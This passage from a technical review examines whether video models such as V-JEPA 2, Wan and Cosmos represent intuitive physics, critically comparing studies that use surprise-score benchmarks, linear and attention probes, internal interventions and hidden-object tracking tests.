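V-JEPA behaved on GRASP as a model with some knowledge of gravity and inertia should, but it did the opposite on IntPhys, where it had scored 98%.

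Two of the three rows in the GRASP result have another possible explanation. The standard training recipe that Garrido and colleagues describe includes left-right flips of the training clips, so V-JEPA's indifference to such flips may come directly from training. An upside-down video puts the floor at the top of the picture, which rarely happens in ordinary footage, so V-JEPA could react to the unfamiliar scene without representing gravity. Reversing the video is the better test because it changes only the order of the frames.

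In the simplest IntPhys permanence videos, a screen rises and then drops again, which looks much the same backwards. If many IntPhys videos are like this, reversal breaks few physical laws, and the missing reaction to it is less of a problem than it seems. The reaction to left-right flips is harder to explain, since flipping leaves the physics intact and training should have made flips familiar.

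In *YoCausal*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) played 1,232 real videos forwards and backwards and scored 13 video generators with the same noise-based error as *LikePhys*. Their Reverse Surprise Index is the share of videos in which the reversed version gets the higher error. Reversal has its own confound, because a model can score well on this index by learning that cars usually drive forwards, without representing any cause and effect. Xie, Li and colleagues tried to remove this confound.

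Xie and colleagues therefore asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to sort the videos into those with a clear cause and effect, such as a hammer shattering a vase, and those without, such as a car cruising along a road. They then subtracted the second group's index from the first's. A generator that gave the reversed version the higher error in 60% of the causal videos and 55% of the others would score 5 percentage points. The subtraction changed the ranking considerably. The LTX-Video models and HunyuanVideo did well on the plain index but poorly on the difference, which suggests that these models had learned the usual direction of events more than their causes.

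The subtraction works only if reversal disturbs ordinary motion equally in both groups. Xie and colleagues checked that the groups contain nearly the same amount of motion, but this is limited evidence because reversing a video leaves the amount of motion almost unchanged. A shattering vase and a cruising car can involve equal amounts of motion, but fragments flying together into a vase form a much stranger pattern than a car moving backwards. A generator could detect that pattern and produce a positive difference without representing what the hammer does.

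### Errors at the place of the violation

If a high error is a reaction to a violation, it should occur where and when the violation appears. Xu and Cai tested this with pairs of videos. They marked the first frame in which the relevant object differs between the two videos, and then the image patches where its outlines differ. The global score averages the error over all patches after that frame, while the local score averages it over only the marked patches.

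The global and local scores can disagree because most of the picture has nothing to do with the violation. In one pair, the local error was 0.0691 higher for the impossible video than for the possible one, as it should be, but the global error was 0.0169 lower. If the marked patches make up 5% of the total, the difference across the other 95% must average about −0.021, which outweighs the local difference because it covers so much more of the picture. In another pair, the local error was 0.0318 lower for the impossible video, but the usual method would count the pair as a success because the global error was 0.0007 higher.

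Xu and Cai report how often the two scores agreed across 150 pairs from Physical Concepts. They used the early version of their BabyView model, saved after 10,000 training steps.

| | Global score right | Global score wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Local score right** | 47 | 24 | 71 |
| **Local score wrong** | 19 | 60 | 79 |
| **Total** | 66 | 84 | 150 |

The two scores gave different results on 43 of the 150 pairs (28.7%). Of the 66 pairs that the global score, the usual method, counts as correct, 19 had no supporting evidence at the violation itself. The local score was right on 71 pairs (47.3%), compared with 44% for the global score. Random guessing would get between 63 and 87 pairs right in about 95% of runs, a range that includes both totals. The 24 pairs that only the local score got right (top right of the table) are therefore not evidence of knowledge that the global score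 missed. This model was too weak to show which score is better.

Xu and Cai averaged the difference in error over pairs where both the local and global scores were correct. The local average rose during training, while the global average stayed low. This may mean that the model's errors were becoming more concentrated on the violation. But including only correct pairs guarantees a positive average, and the average would also rise if all local differences grew, including those in the wrong direction. Accuracy on Physical Concepts was still close to 50% at the end of training. On the first IntPhys, local accuracy rose only from about 50% to the mid-50s.

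The larger models provide better evidence. The Huge versions of V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2 remained fairly accurate on the principle that objects keep their features when Xu and Cai counted only the marked patches. But all four models they tested scored below 50% on both measures for the principle that moving objects do not change direction without cause.

Even an error confined to the marked patches may have a cause other than the violation. These patches are, by definition, where the two videos look different, so one video may be harder to predict there for reasons unrelated to physical possibility. In an example from IntPhys, three of the models had higher errors for the possible video at exactly the marked place. Xu and Cai suspect that the object's motion caused this, since the object moved only in the possible video.

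### The case for surprise scores

Defenders of the method can reply that the matched sets in the first IntPhys benchmark already cancel out a preference for one ending, so that preference alone can't explain V-JEPA's 98% score there.

The same design can also make low scores misleading. V-JEPA 2 would score close to 50% on the platform and gap videos combined, even though it responded strongly and consistently to the path of the ball. IntPhys 2 also crosses outcomes with settings, so a score near chance there could result from strong responses that cancel out. Reporting accuracy separately for each setting would reveal this.

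Using a video's highest error instead of its average also reduces the influence of the background. On the IntPhys permanence videos, Garrido and colleagues found an average peak of about 0.61 for impossible events and 0.58 for possible ones. That difference is larger than the normal spread among the possible videos, unlike the difference in average error. A brief violation should produce a short burst of error, but teleporting objects would also produce one because their motion is unusual.

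Surprise scores have also proved useful for choosing among generated videos. *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) generated 16 candidate videos for each prompt and kept the one with the lowest V-JEPA 2 surprise score. This raised Sora 2's score on Physics-IQ from 42.3 to 46.4 and Wan 2.2's from 38.3 to 44.4. Choosing with VideoMAE, which predicts pixels, changed these scores by less than one point. In a separate comparison, people preferred videos from the V-JEPA 2 method more often than ordinarily generated ones.

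These gains show that V-JEPA 2's errors help identify which videos resemble real events. They are weaker evidence that the errors rise because a physical law has been broken. Rädsch and colleagues found that part of a Physics-IQ score reflects incidental movement, so a selector that favoured natural-looking motion could improve the score without detecting any violation. Internò and colleagues also improved Physics-IQ scores by selecting among candidate videos, using encoders trained only on still images. They report that their method picked better candidates than V-JEPA 2 from the same pool.

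## What physical information do video models hold inside?

In 2026, several studies used probes to look inside video models for physical information that surprise scores might miss. The probes could read speed, direction, gravity and whether an event is possible. Probe scores vary widely, and few of the studies tested whether the models use this information.

### How a probing study works

Suppose researchers want to know whether a video model represents the direction a ball rolls. They render a few hundred videos with known directions and run them through the frozen model. Each layer of the model turns the previous layer's output into a new list of numbers for every image patch at every moment. The researchers record these lists, usually average them into a single list z per layer, and train a probe to predict the direction from z. They then test the probe on videos it was not trained on.

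For a yes-or-no question, the result is an accuracy. For a quantity such as speed, it is usually

R² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

A perfect probe has an R² of 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average has an R² of 0.

Probes differ in strength. A linear probe can only add up the numbers in z with fixed weights, while a small neural network can also combine them in more complicated ways. An attention-based probe receives the separate lists for all patches and moments and learns which ones to compare.

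A strong probe can pick up information that the model never uses. It can also learn the task itself, using the representation only as a description of the video. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) trained new predictors on each layer of V-JEPA 2. Linear probes could barely separate possible from impossible videos at the first layer, but a predictor trained on that layer did well on the surprise test. They think the predictor had learned what the layer lacked.

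Each of these problems has at least a partial remedy:

| Possible problem | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The probe memorises videos, or the test has a flaw that rewards it anyway | Retrain it with random labels; its score on new videos should fall to chance |
| The probe recognises particular scenes | Keep all versions of a scene on the same side of the split between training and test |
| The input already contained the answer in an easy form | Train an equally strong probe on the input or on simple pixel statistics |
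| The model doesn't use the information | Change the representation and check whether the model's output changes |

### Speed, direction and impossible events in V-JEPA 2

Joseph and colleagues trained linear probes on every layer of three sizes of V-JEPA 2, using matched possible and impossible videos from the first IntPhys. Accuracy was near 50% in the early layers and rose sharply, to between 85% and 95%, about a third of the way through the network. It peaked in the middle third and declined towards the output. The largest VideoMAEv2 model showed a similar rise, but the smaller versions did not show it reliably.

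Joseph and colleagues tested which quantities become readable at that depth, using 392 rendered videos of a single ball rolling in a straight line. Probes could read the ball's speed from the earliest layers, but its direction reliably only from about a third of the way through the model. Before that point, information about direction was spread across the picture, and no single patch contained enough to read it. From there on, individual patches were sufficient, and a probe trained on one half of the picture began to work on the other half.

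Probes that detected shuffled frames showed the jump at this depth, but probes that counted objects or classified still images did not. The change therefore seems to involve combining information over time.

Joseph and colleagues then asked whether V-JEPA 2 uses its representation of motion direction when it represents an event as impossible, as a physics engine might. Each linear probe's weights define a direction in the model's representation space, so the researchers could measure the overlap between the directions used by the motion-direction probes and those used by the impossible-event probes. The overlap was 7% to 13%, about what two random sets of the same sizes would share. Joseph and colleagues conclude that V-JEPA 2 has separate representations for separate tasks, which they take as support for heuristic accounts of intuitive physics.

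The measurement doesn't fully support that conclusion. Two of the three kinds of violation in IntPhys are objects that vanish and objects that change shape, and the direction of motion has little bearing on either. Even a perfect physics engine could store whether an event is impossible separately from which way an object is moving. Comparing only violations of continuity, where an object's path matters, would be a fairer test of reuse.

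### Was the information already in the input?

*The Invisible Hand of Physics* applied linear probes to three video generators, Wan, CogVideoX and LTX. These models generate video by removing noise step by step, so they don't ordinarily produce representations of an existing video. To obtain them, the study ran the process backwards in 100 steps, from a real video to noise, and recorded the representations along the way. Averaged over IntPhys and InfLevel, probes on Wan classified 81.3% of single videos correctly, compared with 71.4% for V-JEPA 2 Large.

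These generators work on a compressed version of each video, made by a separate network. Linear probes on the compressed video scored 50%, which is chance. The team concluded that the generator itself constructs the information about physical plausibility.

In *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, Ghorbani (2026) showed that the 50% result depends on the probe. Ghorbani took the IntPhys videos as compressed by Wan 2.1, divided the picture into a 4 × 4 grid, and calculated the size of the change in each cell from one frame to the next. A linear readout of these sizes correctly ranked 77.9% of the pairs of possible and impossible videos. Adding the compressed values raised this to 79.6%.

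A linear probe on the compressed video cannot calculate the absolute size of a change. If a vanishing object makes its patch lighter in one video and darker in another, the two changes have opposite signs and no fixed weight suits both. The information must still have been in the compressed video, in a form that a linear probe could not read, because the generator computes every layer from that video, a text prompt and sometimes random noise. No layer can contain more information about the video than its input does, although it can make the information easier to read.

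Ghorbani's result also changes the baseline for IntPhys. A readout trained on the benchmark's labels can correctly rank about 80% of pairs using a crude measure of how much each part of the picture changes, so a trained probe's score of 80% on pairs is not evidence that a model holds any information about objects. On single videos, the same readout reached only 62%. The generator probes scored much higher on single videos, which suggests that the generators make plausibility easier to read out, though the two studies split their data differently.

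Ghorbani's main experiments concern models that generate human movement from text. At each step, such a model produces an estimate of the finished movement, so one can check whether its layers hold information that the estimate does not yet show. With the usual linear probes, a layer predicted the final movement's balance better than the estimate did (R² of 0.84 against 0.72). When Ghorbani tuned strong readouts equally carefully for both, the estimate predicted balance better (0.89 against 0.86), and adding the layer to it did not improve the prediction. The exception was how fast a jumping body would fall, where adding a layer raised the R² by about 0.08 early in the process. These models do not process video, but any claim that a generator holds more information than its output shows requires equally strong readouts for its layers and its output.

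Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, probed for physical quantities instead of a yes-or-no label. They simulated 200 videos each of a rolling ball, two colliding balls, and a ball thrown under varying gravity. They added noise to the compressed videos, ran each through a generator once, and trained linear probes on the result. When they shuffled the true values between videos, the average R² fell to −0.06, as expected.

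With signal and noise equally strong, the R² values were:

| Quantity | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of a rolling ball | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Strength of gravity | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Angle between two balls' paths before they collide | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.03 |

Matching probes on the input did almost as well for speed, trailing by only 0.13 or 0.14, but they trailed by 0.31 to 0.69 for gravity. Gravity is harder to read from the input because it shows up only in how an object's speed changes over several frames. The input probes were linear too, so a better readout of the input might narrow this gap as well.

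These scores come from the 1–2% of the representation at the ball's position. When Kneifl and colleagues averaged over the whole picture instead, the R² for gravity in Wan fell from 0.92 to 0.13. Most other studies also average over the whole picture, so they may miss information that a model stores only at the object's position.

The probes for Wan and CogVideoX also worked fairly well on new scenes, such as those with a soda can instead of the ball or five balls instead of two. Applied unchanged, the probes often gave values that were too high or too low overall. After Kneifl and colleagues corrected the scale and offset using ten videos from the new scene, the median R² was 0.88 for Wan and 0.91 for CogVideoX, but only 0.30 for Open-Sora, even though its speed probe had done well on the original scenes.

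### The same videos with three kinds of probe

*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, by a University of Amsterdam team, compares probes of different strength. The team kept the 4,943 matched pairs from MVPBench whose questions are about whether an event is plausible, and trained probes to label each video as possible or impossible without using the question. The scores below measure pair consistency, where chance is 25%.

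| Probe | V-JEPA | VideoMAE | LTX-Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 47.5% | 35.8% | 50.2% |
| Small neural network | 87.7% | 64.7% | 68.6% |
| Attention-based | 95.0% | 91.9% | 83.0% |

The choice of probe affects the results here more than the choice of model does, and it changes how the models rank. LTX-Video, the only generator of the three, comes first with a linear probe and last with an attention-based one. This helps explain why *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, which used linear probes, ranked generators above V-JEPA 2, while the Amsterdam team ranked them below it.

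The team checked the attention-based probes by altering the test videos. Shuffling the frames lowered V-JEPA's score from 95% to 72%, and replacing each video with a single repeated frame lowered it to 11%. The probe therefore needs several frames and makes some use of their order, but it can still judge most pairs correctly when the frames are shuffled.

For the third check, the team retrained the probe with labels shuffled within each pair. The score on new pairs fell to 10%, and accuracy on single videos fell to 51%. The pair score is below the 25% expected from guessing because the retrained probe usually gave both videos the same label. This result rules out a flaw in the test that would reward any trained probe, but the probe may still have learned to detect violations by itself when trained on the true labels. Nothing learned from random labels would carry over to new videos, so even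 a probe that could learn the whole task would fail this check. Training the same probe on an untrained network would be more informative, because a high score there could not come from anything the video model had learned.

The probe may well have learned part of the task from its training. It trained on 2,965 pairs and was tested on pairs from the same sources, with the same types of violation. About 55% of the pairs come from InfLevel, whose designers forbid training even a linear probe on their videos for this reason. Without such training, V-JEPA's surprise scores were right on only 62% of InfLevel pairs and 66% of GRASP pairs. The probe's 95% score shows that V-JEPA's representations contain enough information to tell these videos apart, and that a few thousand labelled examples are enough to extract it.

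### Why one model family scores between 39% and 94%

In addition to their prediction-error experiments, Hristov and colleagues trained linear probes on IntPhys 2. A probe on the giant version of V-JEPA 2 separated possible from impossible videos with 57.9% accuracy. Another probe on the same representations identified which of four appearances a video had, such as shifted hue or changed brightness, with 97.7% accuracy.

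Their result looks hard to reconcile with the others, although all of these studies probed V-JEPA 2:

| Source | Videos | Probe | Scoring | Result | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph and colleagues | IntPhys | Linear, middle layers | Accuracy | About 85–95% | 50% |
| *The Invisible Hand of Physics* | IntPhys and InfLevel | Linear, average of all layers | Single videos | 71.4% | 50% |
| Hristov and colleagues | IntPhys 2 | Linear | Single videos | 57.9% | 50% |
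| *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* | IntPhys 2 | Linear, best of four layers | Strict rule for four videos | 38.6% | 16.7% |
| *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* | IntPhys 2 | Attention-based, best of four layers | Strict rule for four videos | 66.0% | 16.7% |
| *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* | MVPBench | Attention-based, best of four layers | Both videos in a pair | 94.4% | 25% |

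Much of the difference comes from the videos. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, every model scored far lower on IntPhys 2 than on the older benchmarks, just as models do when judged by surprise scores.

Scoring rules explain another part. The 38.6% is well above chance under the strict rule, although it looks like the worst result in the table. If the four scores are independent and normally distributed, with one average for possible videos and another for impossible ones, then 38.6% under the strict rule is equivalent to ranking about 71% of pairs correctly, where each pair has one possible and one impossible video. Single-video accuracy tends to be lower than that because the probe must use one cutoff for all scenes.

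A probe's score also depends on whether it is averaged over layers or taken from the best one. A probe that scores 50% in the first third of a network and 85% in the rest has a best-layer score of 85% but an average of only 73%. V-JEPA 2 has roughly this profile on IntPhys, according to Joseph and colleagues. In Wan, only the first few layers were weak, so averaging probably exaggerated Wan's lead. Reporting the best layer can instead overstate a score, because the highest of several results may be partly luck. The Amsterdam team chose among four layers for V-JEPA 2 but among 40 combinations of layer and noise level for LTX-Video, so luck could have raised LTX-Video's score more.

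Chance could strongly affect the IntPhys 2 results. The Amsterdam team's test set had 51 scenes, so each scene is worth about two percentage points. One training run of the attention-based probe on V-JEPA 2 scored 78.4%, but the other two averaged about 60%, for a three-run average of 66.0%. VideoMAE's 73.9%, the best result on this benchmark, is therefore not clearly better than V-JEPA 2's result.

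How a study splits its videos between training and test also affects what a score means. Hristov and colleagues and the Amsterdam team kept all versions of an IntPhys 2 scene on the same side of the split, so they tested their probes on new scenes. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* reports a 60/40 split but does not specify whether it kept matched videos together. If it did not, part of the score may reflect features of particular scenes.

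One direct conflict remains. Hristov and colleagues found that VideoMAE2 performed at chance on IntPhys 2, scoring 49.2%, while the Amsterdam team's linear probe on the same model family passed the strict rule in 51.0% of scenes, about three times the chance rate. The results may conflict because ranking videos within a scene removes differences between scenes, which could hide a weak signal when videos are scored individually. Neither study tested this explanation.

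The 57.9% for V-JEPA 2, from a test that included the recoloured videos, is only modest evidence. On the original videos alone, accuracy was 54.8%. That was 3.1 percentage points higher than a probe on simple pixel statistics, a difference too small to rule out chance. The 97.7% for appearance does not measure how much more information V-JEPA 2 holds about colour, because the tasks differ in difficulty. Pixel statistics alone identified the appearance 79.1% of the time.

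V-JEPA 2 seems to become less sensitive to colour in its later layers. Shifting the hue moved the representation by about 57% of the typical distance between two unrelated videos at the first layer, but by only 8% at the last. A probe could still read the appearance easily, which shows that probes can extract information that makes up only a small part of a representation.

### Which interventions changed the output?

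Hristov's team and the Amsterdam team altered the videos but not the representations inside the models, so their probes can't show what information the models use. Three of the other studies intervened inside the models, though they measured the effect in different ways.

| Source | Change inside the model | Measured by | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph and colleagues | Block attention between nearby moments | Probes | Accuracy on impossible events falls from 78% to 52% |
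| Joseph and colleagues | Push the representation towards one direction of motion | A separate probe | Average distance from the target direction falls from 83° to 12° |
| *The Invisible Hand of Physics* | Add noise to one layer during generation | Probes applied to the generated video | Videos score as less plausible, most of all after noise in early layers in two of the three generators |
| Kneifl and colleagues | Push the representation towards "rolls right" | The ball's path in the generated video | 31–45% of left-rolling balls roll right |

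Attention is the operation by which a layer combines information from different patches and moments. Joseph and colleagues blocked it over short distances in the layers where direction becomes readable. Blocking attention between nearby moments reduced the accuracy of the probe for impossible events almost to chance, but the R² for direction fell only from 0.97 to 0.83. Blocking attention across both space and time nearly destroyed the direction information (an R² of 0.14) but left accuracy on impossible events at 62%. Image classification barely changed, so this damage was not general. These results are better evidence than the overlap measurement for their view that the two kinds of information are separate, since each can survive damage that largely removes the other.

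In their other experiment, Joseph and colleagues edited V-JEPA 2's activations to change the direction that a probe reads from them. Pushing the activations along a single probe's weights had little effect, but pushing them along the weights of 20 successive probes brought the reading to within about 12° of the target. The change also appeared in the readings of a probe trained on other videos. However, they did not measure whether V-JEPA 2's own predictions changed to match.

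The noise experiment in *The Invisible Hand of Physics* altered the generated videos, but the result is hard to interpret. Noise in an early layer disturbs everything that later layers compute, including shapes and textures, so a probe may score a damaged video as implausible for reasons unrelated to physics. The layers where noise did the most harm also differed from those where plausibility was easiest to decode.

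Kneifl and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a representation affects what a model produces. They chose 52 random starting points from which each generator normally produced a ball rolling left. During the first quarter of generation, they pushed the representation at one layer towards the pattern that their probe associated with rolling right. A tracking program then classified the ball as rolling right in 45% of cases for Wan, 35% for CogVideoX and 31% for Open-Sora. When the text prompt was used instead to ask for a ball rolling right, the rates were 30%, 2% and 4%. Pushing the representation the opposite way never made a ball roll right, so random damage does not explain the reversals.

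The push did damage the videos, though. Even when Kneifl and colleagues pushed left, the way the balls were already rolling, the program could classify the motion as leftward in only 77% of Wan's videos, 50% of CogVideoX's and 33% of Open-Sora's. The method also failed for the other quantities, such as speed and gravity. It worked for direction only when the push had a separate component for every position and moment in the video. Such a push might act as a template, placing the ball further to the right in each frame, without changing any general representation of direction.

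The experiment also doesn't test whether the generators represent physical laws. Kneifl and colleagues point out that their probes read states, not the rules that connect them. In terms of the ball example, they found evidence of s_t but did not test T. To test T, one could place a wall to the ball's right, apply the same push, and check whether the ball stops when it reaches the wall.

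## Do video models keep a record of what they cannot see?

In video, a hidden state may be the location of an object that has gone out of view, or a property such as mass or friction, which a viewer can infer only from how things move. But most of what probes recovered from video models in 2026, such as a ball's speed, was about visible objects.

### A shell game for machines

*CATER* (Girdhar and Ramanan, 2019) is a video benchmark based on the shell game, in which a player follows a ball hidden under moving cups. Its computer-generated videos last 12.5 seconds and show simple objects moving around a table. A cone can land on a golden object called the snitch and slide away with it inside, and a larger cone can then cover the first. The model has to name the square of a 6 × 6 grid that the snitch is in when the video ends.

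One surface heuristic is to answer with the square where the snitch was last visible. This works if the snitch is in view at the end, or if a cone covers it and stays put. It fails if a cone carries the snitch to another square and still hides it at the end. Suppose that in 100 videos, the snitch ends up visible in 55, covered by a cone that stays put in 20, and hidden under a cone that has carried it to another square in 25. The heuristic would score 75% without tracking anything under a cone.

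Overall scores on CATER are therefore hard to interpret. In *Hopper*, Zhou, Kadav and colleagues (2021) reached 73.2% with a system that detects objects, links them into tracks, and jumps between critical frames, such as those where an object disappears. They also built a second dataset, CATER-h, to reduce what they call temporal bias in the original and to require more steps of reasoning. Accuracy on only the videos where a cone carries the snitch away would measure state tracking more directly.

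### Reading the prediction for a hidden region

A single answer at the end of a video doesn't show when a model lost track of an object. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) measured the timing in steps of about a quarter of a second. Xie and Alanwar developed the method after finding that V-JEPA 2's prediction error on filmed magic tricks followed the amount of motion, not the moments viewers rated as surprising.

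They rendered pairs of videos in which a ball rolls along a row. Both videos are identical up to a certain moment, after which the ball continues in one and is gone from the other. From then on, Xie and Alanwar withheld the strip along the ball's path from the model. The frozen encoder processed the rest of the picture, and the frozen predictor filled in an internal representation ẑ for the missing strip. The researchers also encoded both complete videos, which gave them z_present and z_absent for the same strip. They counted the prediction as "ball present" if

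‖ẑ − z_present‖₁ < ‖ẑ − z_absent‖₁

The two videos differ only inside the strip, so the model's input after that moment is the same for both. Any information ẑ contains about the ball must come from the earlier frames.

Xie and Alanwar repeated the test in 60 scenes. A predictor that always filled the gap with plain background would score 0%, not 50%, so as a control they ran the same test on scenes that never contained a ball. They also calculated the score for copying the last view of the strip, much like the last-position heuristic in CATER. The table shows how often the Huge version of V-JEPA 2 predicted "present".

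| Time since last visible | Moving ball | No ball drawn | Copy of last view | Stationary ball | No ball drawn | Copy of last view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 92% | 30% | 98% | 100% | 67% | 92% |
| 0.27 s | 0% | 0% | 100% | 83% | 23% | 80% |
| 0.53 s | 18% | 2% | 92% | 63% | 7% | 98% |
| 1.07 s | 3% | 0% | 58% | 52% | 0% | 98% |
| 2.93 s | 0% | 0% | 8% | 25% | 2% | 100% |

The model lost the moving ball almost at once. The first reading of 92% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model also predicted a ball in 30% of scenes that never contained one. The stationary ball lasted longer. From about half a second on, the Huge model retained it in 41% of scenes on average, compared with 16% for the Large model and 13% for the Giant model. Copying the last view would have retained it in at least 97% of scenes.

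In another version, an opaque box visibly closes over the ball, then either moves or stays put before it opens. When the box opened after half a second, the Huge model predicted a ball inside in only 5% of scenes, whether or not the box had moved. After longer delays, it did so in 0% to 17% of scenes.

These percentages make the ball's disappearance look more complete than it is, because a small shift in ẑ can change the answer in most scenes at once. Xie and Alanwar also placed the predictions on a scale from 0 (ball absent) to 1 (ball present). Half a second after the moving ball went out of view, the average prediction was 0.43, compared with 0.14 when there had never been a ball and 0.87 for the copied view. The predictions therefore retain some trace of the ball, but usually not enough to be closer to the video with the ball than to the one without it.

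### Where the ball gets lost

The encoder extracts information that the predictor fails to use. A linear probe on the encoder detected a visible ball perfectly, even one with a radius of four pixels. For 3.5 seconds after the event, a probe on the box's patches also identified whether the ball was inside, with 91% to 100% accuracy. When Xie and Alanwar applied the encoder's probe to the predictor's output, the probe found the ball in the box in 2% of scenes after half a second and in none after that.

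The encoder processes all 32 frames of a window together, including those from before the box closed, so the probe's success shows only that the information is available within the window, not that the encoder remembers the ball.

The predictor may fill gaps from nearby patches at the same moment instead of using the past. When Xie and Alanwar made the ball visible again in the last four frames, the prediction changed only in the step just before it reappeared, from 0% "present" to 15%. A second test supports this explanation for one version of the model. V-JEPA's training hides about 90% of the picture, whereas the main test hides only the strip. Xie and Alanwar therefore hid a block in every frame and a random 90% of the rest, and showed the ball for 2.1 seconds before it entered the block. With so few neighbouring patches visible, the Huge model retained the moving ball for 1.1 seconds.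 The Large and giant versions still lost it within 0.3 seconds.

Cosmos, which predicts the next part of a video piece by piece, did better with boxes that stayed still. Xie and Alanwar tested whether it gave a higher probability to a ball in the opened box when the ball had been shut inside than when the ball had left the picture as the box closed. For a stationary box, it did so in 97% of scenes after about one second and 87% after two. For a moving box, it did so in only 53% and 23%. A weaker control, a video that never showed a ball, would have hidden this failure. Compared with that control, the probability was higher in at least 90% of scenes even for a moving box, apparently because Cosmos gave a higher probability to a ball anywhere in the picture once the video had shown one.

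All these tests use simple rendered scenes, and Xie and Alanwar did not run the paired test on real footage of hidden objects. They also did not test a model with a built-in memory, which would have shown how high a score the method can produce.

### Which training closed the gap?

Further training changed what the predictors retained. Xie and Alanwar trained the Huge model's predictor on clips of people and robots handling objects, often hiding part of the picture from a random moment onwards instead of throughout the clip. The predictor then retained a moving ball for 1.1 seconds and a stationary one to the end of the test. To find out where it placed the moving ball, they added a third reference video in which the ball stops where it was last visible. After 0.8 seconds, 77% of the predictions were closest to that video and 18% to the one in which the ball kept moving, so the predictor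 had mostly learned the last-position heuristic.

After further training with V-JEPA's usual masks, which hide the same block throughout a clip, the Large model kept track of a hidden moving ball for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds but still usually lost a stationary one. These masks therefore don't prevent a model from learning to follow a hidden object, but it is unclear which other difference from the original training produced the change.

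The Huge model's predictor needed separate training examples for boxes. After 3,000 training steps on synthetic scenes in which a ball enters a box that later opens, it always placed the ball in the opened box, at every delay up to 2.93 seconds, and almost never did so in the controls. This training used the same rendering program as the test, so a high score was likely, but the predictor still scored 85% to 97% with backgrounds from real video. In the test without a box, it often kept predicting a hidden ball even when the final frames showed that the strip was empty. Xie and Alanwar therefore describe what it learned as a prior, a default expectation that later evidence does not correct.

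They also checked whether retaining hidden objects improved the models' scores on the first IntPhys. Three other training sets were made with the same rendering program but left out the special training on opened boxes. Objects moved normally in one set, nothing moved in the second, and every object jumped to a random position in each frame in the third.

| Extra training, Huge model | IntPhys pairs | Moving ball retained after 1.07 s | Ball retained in a box |
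|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | 3% | 0–17% |
| Objects move normally | 94.3% | 88% | 0–30% |
| Nothing moves | 93.8% | 18% | 0–30% |
| Objects jump at random | 88.7% | 58% | 0–30% |
| Balls in boxes | 93.3% | – | 100% |

The models in the second and third rows have almost the same IntPhys score, but one retained a hidden moving ball nearly five times as often as the other. Even training on objects that never persist from one frame to the next raised the score by 4.5 points, perhaps because the model adapted to rendered scenes. Averaging surprise differently changed the ranking of the training sets. A higher IntPhys score is therefore poor evidence that a model has become better at tracking hidden objects.

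A predictor trained on videos of real hands gave a clear example of a surface heuristic. Xie and Alanwar edited a coin onto the open palm in videos of a hand closing and reopening. Trained on clips with a coin and clips without one, the predictor learned to predict a coin whenever the palm had held one, even if the coin had disappeared before the hand closed. After Xie and Alanwar added clips in which the coin disappears, included box scenes and also trained the encoder, the model distinguished all three cases in new videos. But the held-out sets had only 8 and 4 events, and the model's IntPhys score fell to about 30%, well below chance.

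### A gap of almost 200 frames

Bordes and colleagues examined a longer gap in one scene from the debug split of IntPhys 2. They gave the original V-JEPA up to 20 frames of context, using every tenth frame, so the context reached back almost 200 frames. The surprise score rose when a ball entered the picture and sped up. When the ball should have reappeared from behind an occluder, the score was no higher for the impossible videos than for the possible ones. Changing the context or prediction length made no difference.

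Bordes and colleagues conclude that V-JEPA's context was long enough to include the ball, but that the model could not use information from so far back. This conclusion rests on one scene, which is limited evidence. Xie and Alanwar's results suggest that, at least in V-JEPA 2, the problem begins much earlier, while the ball's last appearance is still well inside the context.

If so, a longer window alone will not fix the low scores on IntPhys 2. V-JEPA 2's best setting on the main split covered eight seconds, compared with less than three for V-JEPA, but it scored only about four points higher. Training the Huge version of V-JEPA 2 on videos of balls in boxes did not help either. It scored between 51% and 54% on IntPhys 2 afterwards, about the same as before.

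A model can also lose an object before anything hides it. When Bordes and colleagues converted Cosmos's encoding of the opening frames back into pictures, the ball was missing after a few frames, although it was still visible in the original video. They suspect that the compression step discards small objects. At a higher frame rate, the ball remained visible longer but began to vanish as it approached the occluder. It did not reappear in the predicted frames in either case. A surprise score would not distinguish this failure from a failure of memory.

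### Mass, friction and other hidden properties

*Physion++* (Tung, Ding and colleagues, 2023) tested whether video models infer four properties that can be hidden even when an object is in full view: mass, friction, elasticity (how well an object bounces) and deformability. Each video first shows an object in action so that viewers can infer the property, such as a domino's mass from its collision with another domino. If this disturbs the scene, a curtain closes while the objects return to their places. The video then shows the start of a new event and stops, and the model must predict whether a red object will hit a yellow one.

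The test set has 96 matched pairs of videos for each property. Both videos in a pair show the same image when the new event starts but end differently, so a model that doesn't use the hidden property scores 50%.

Tung and colleagues also removed the opening part that reveals the property. If a model uses that part to infer an object's mass, its accuracy should drop without it. A third version included the outcome, to check whether the method of extracting answers worked at all.

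| 2023 results, average over the four properties | Property revealed | Property not revealed | Outcome shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCVD, which predicts pixels | 54.3% | 54.3% | 59.9% |
| SlotFormer, which represents objects separately | 56.7% | 56.2% | 65.1% |
| DPI-Net, which receives exact 3D positions | 60.2% | 57.5% | 92.2% |

The video models gained almost nothing from the part that reveals the property, so they were apparently not inferring it. The last column makes this conclusion less certain, because SlotFormer was right only 65% of the time even when the video showed whether the objects touched. Its internal representations, or the simple classifier applied to them, lost much of the relevant information, which could have hidden some knowledge of mass or friction.

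DPI-Net is the only model with a large gain on any property. Its accuracy for mass rose from 60.1% to 75.9% when the videos revealed it. Tung and colleagues suggest that DPI-Net may have learned to infer mass. However, they also describe it as receiving the hidden properties as input. If so, it did not need to infer mass, and the gain must have another cause.

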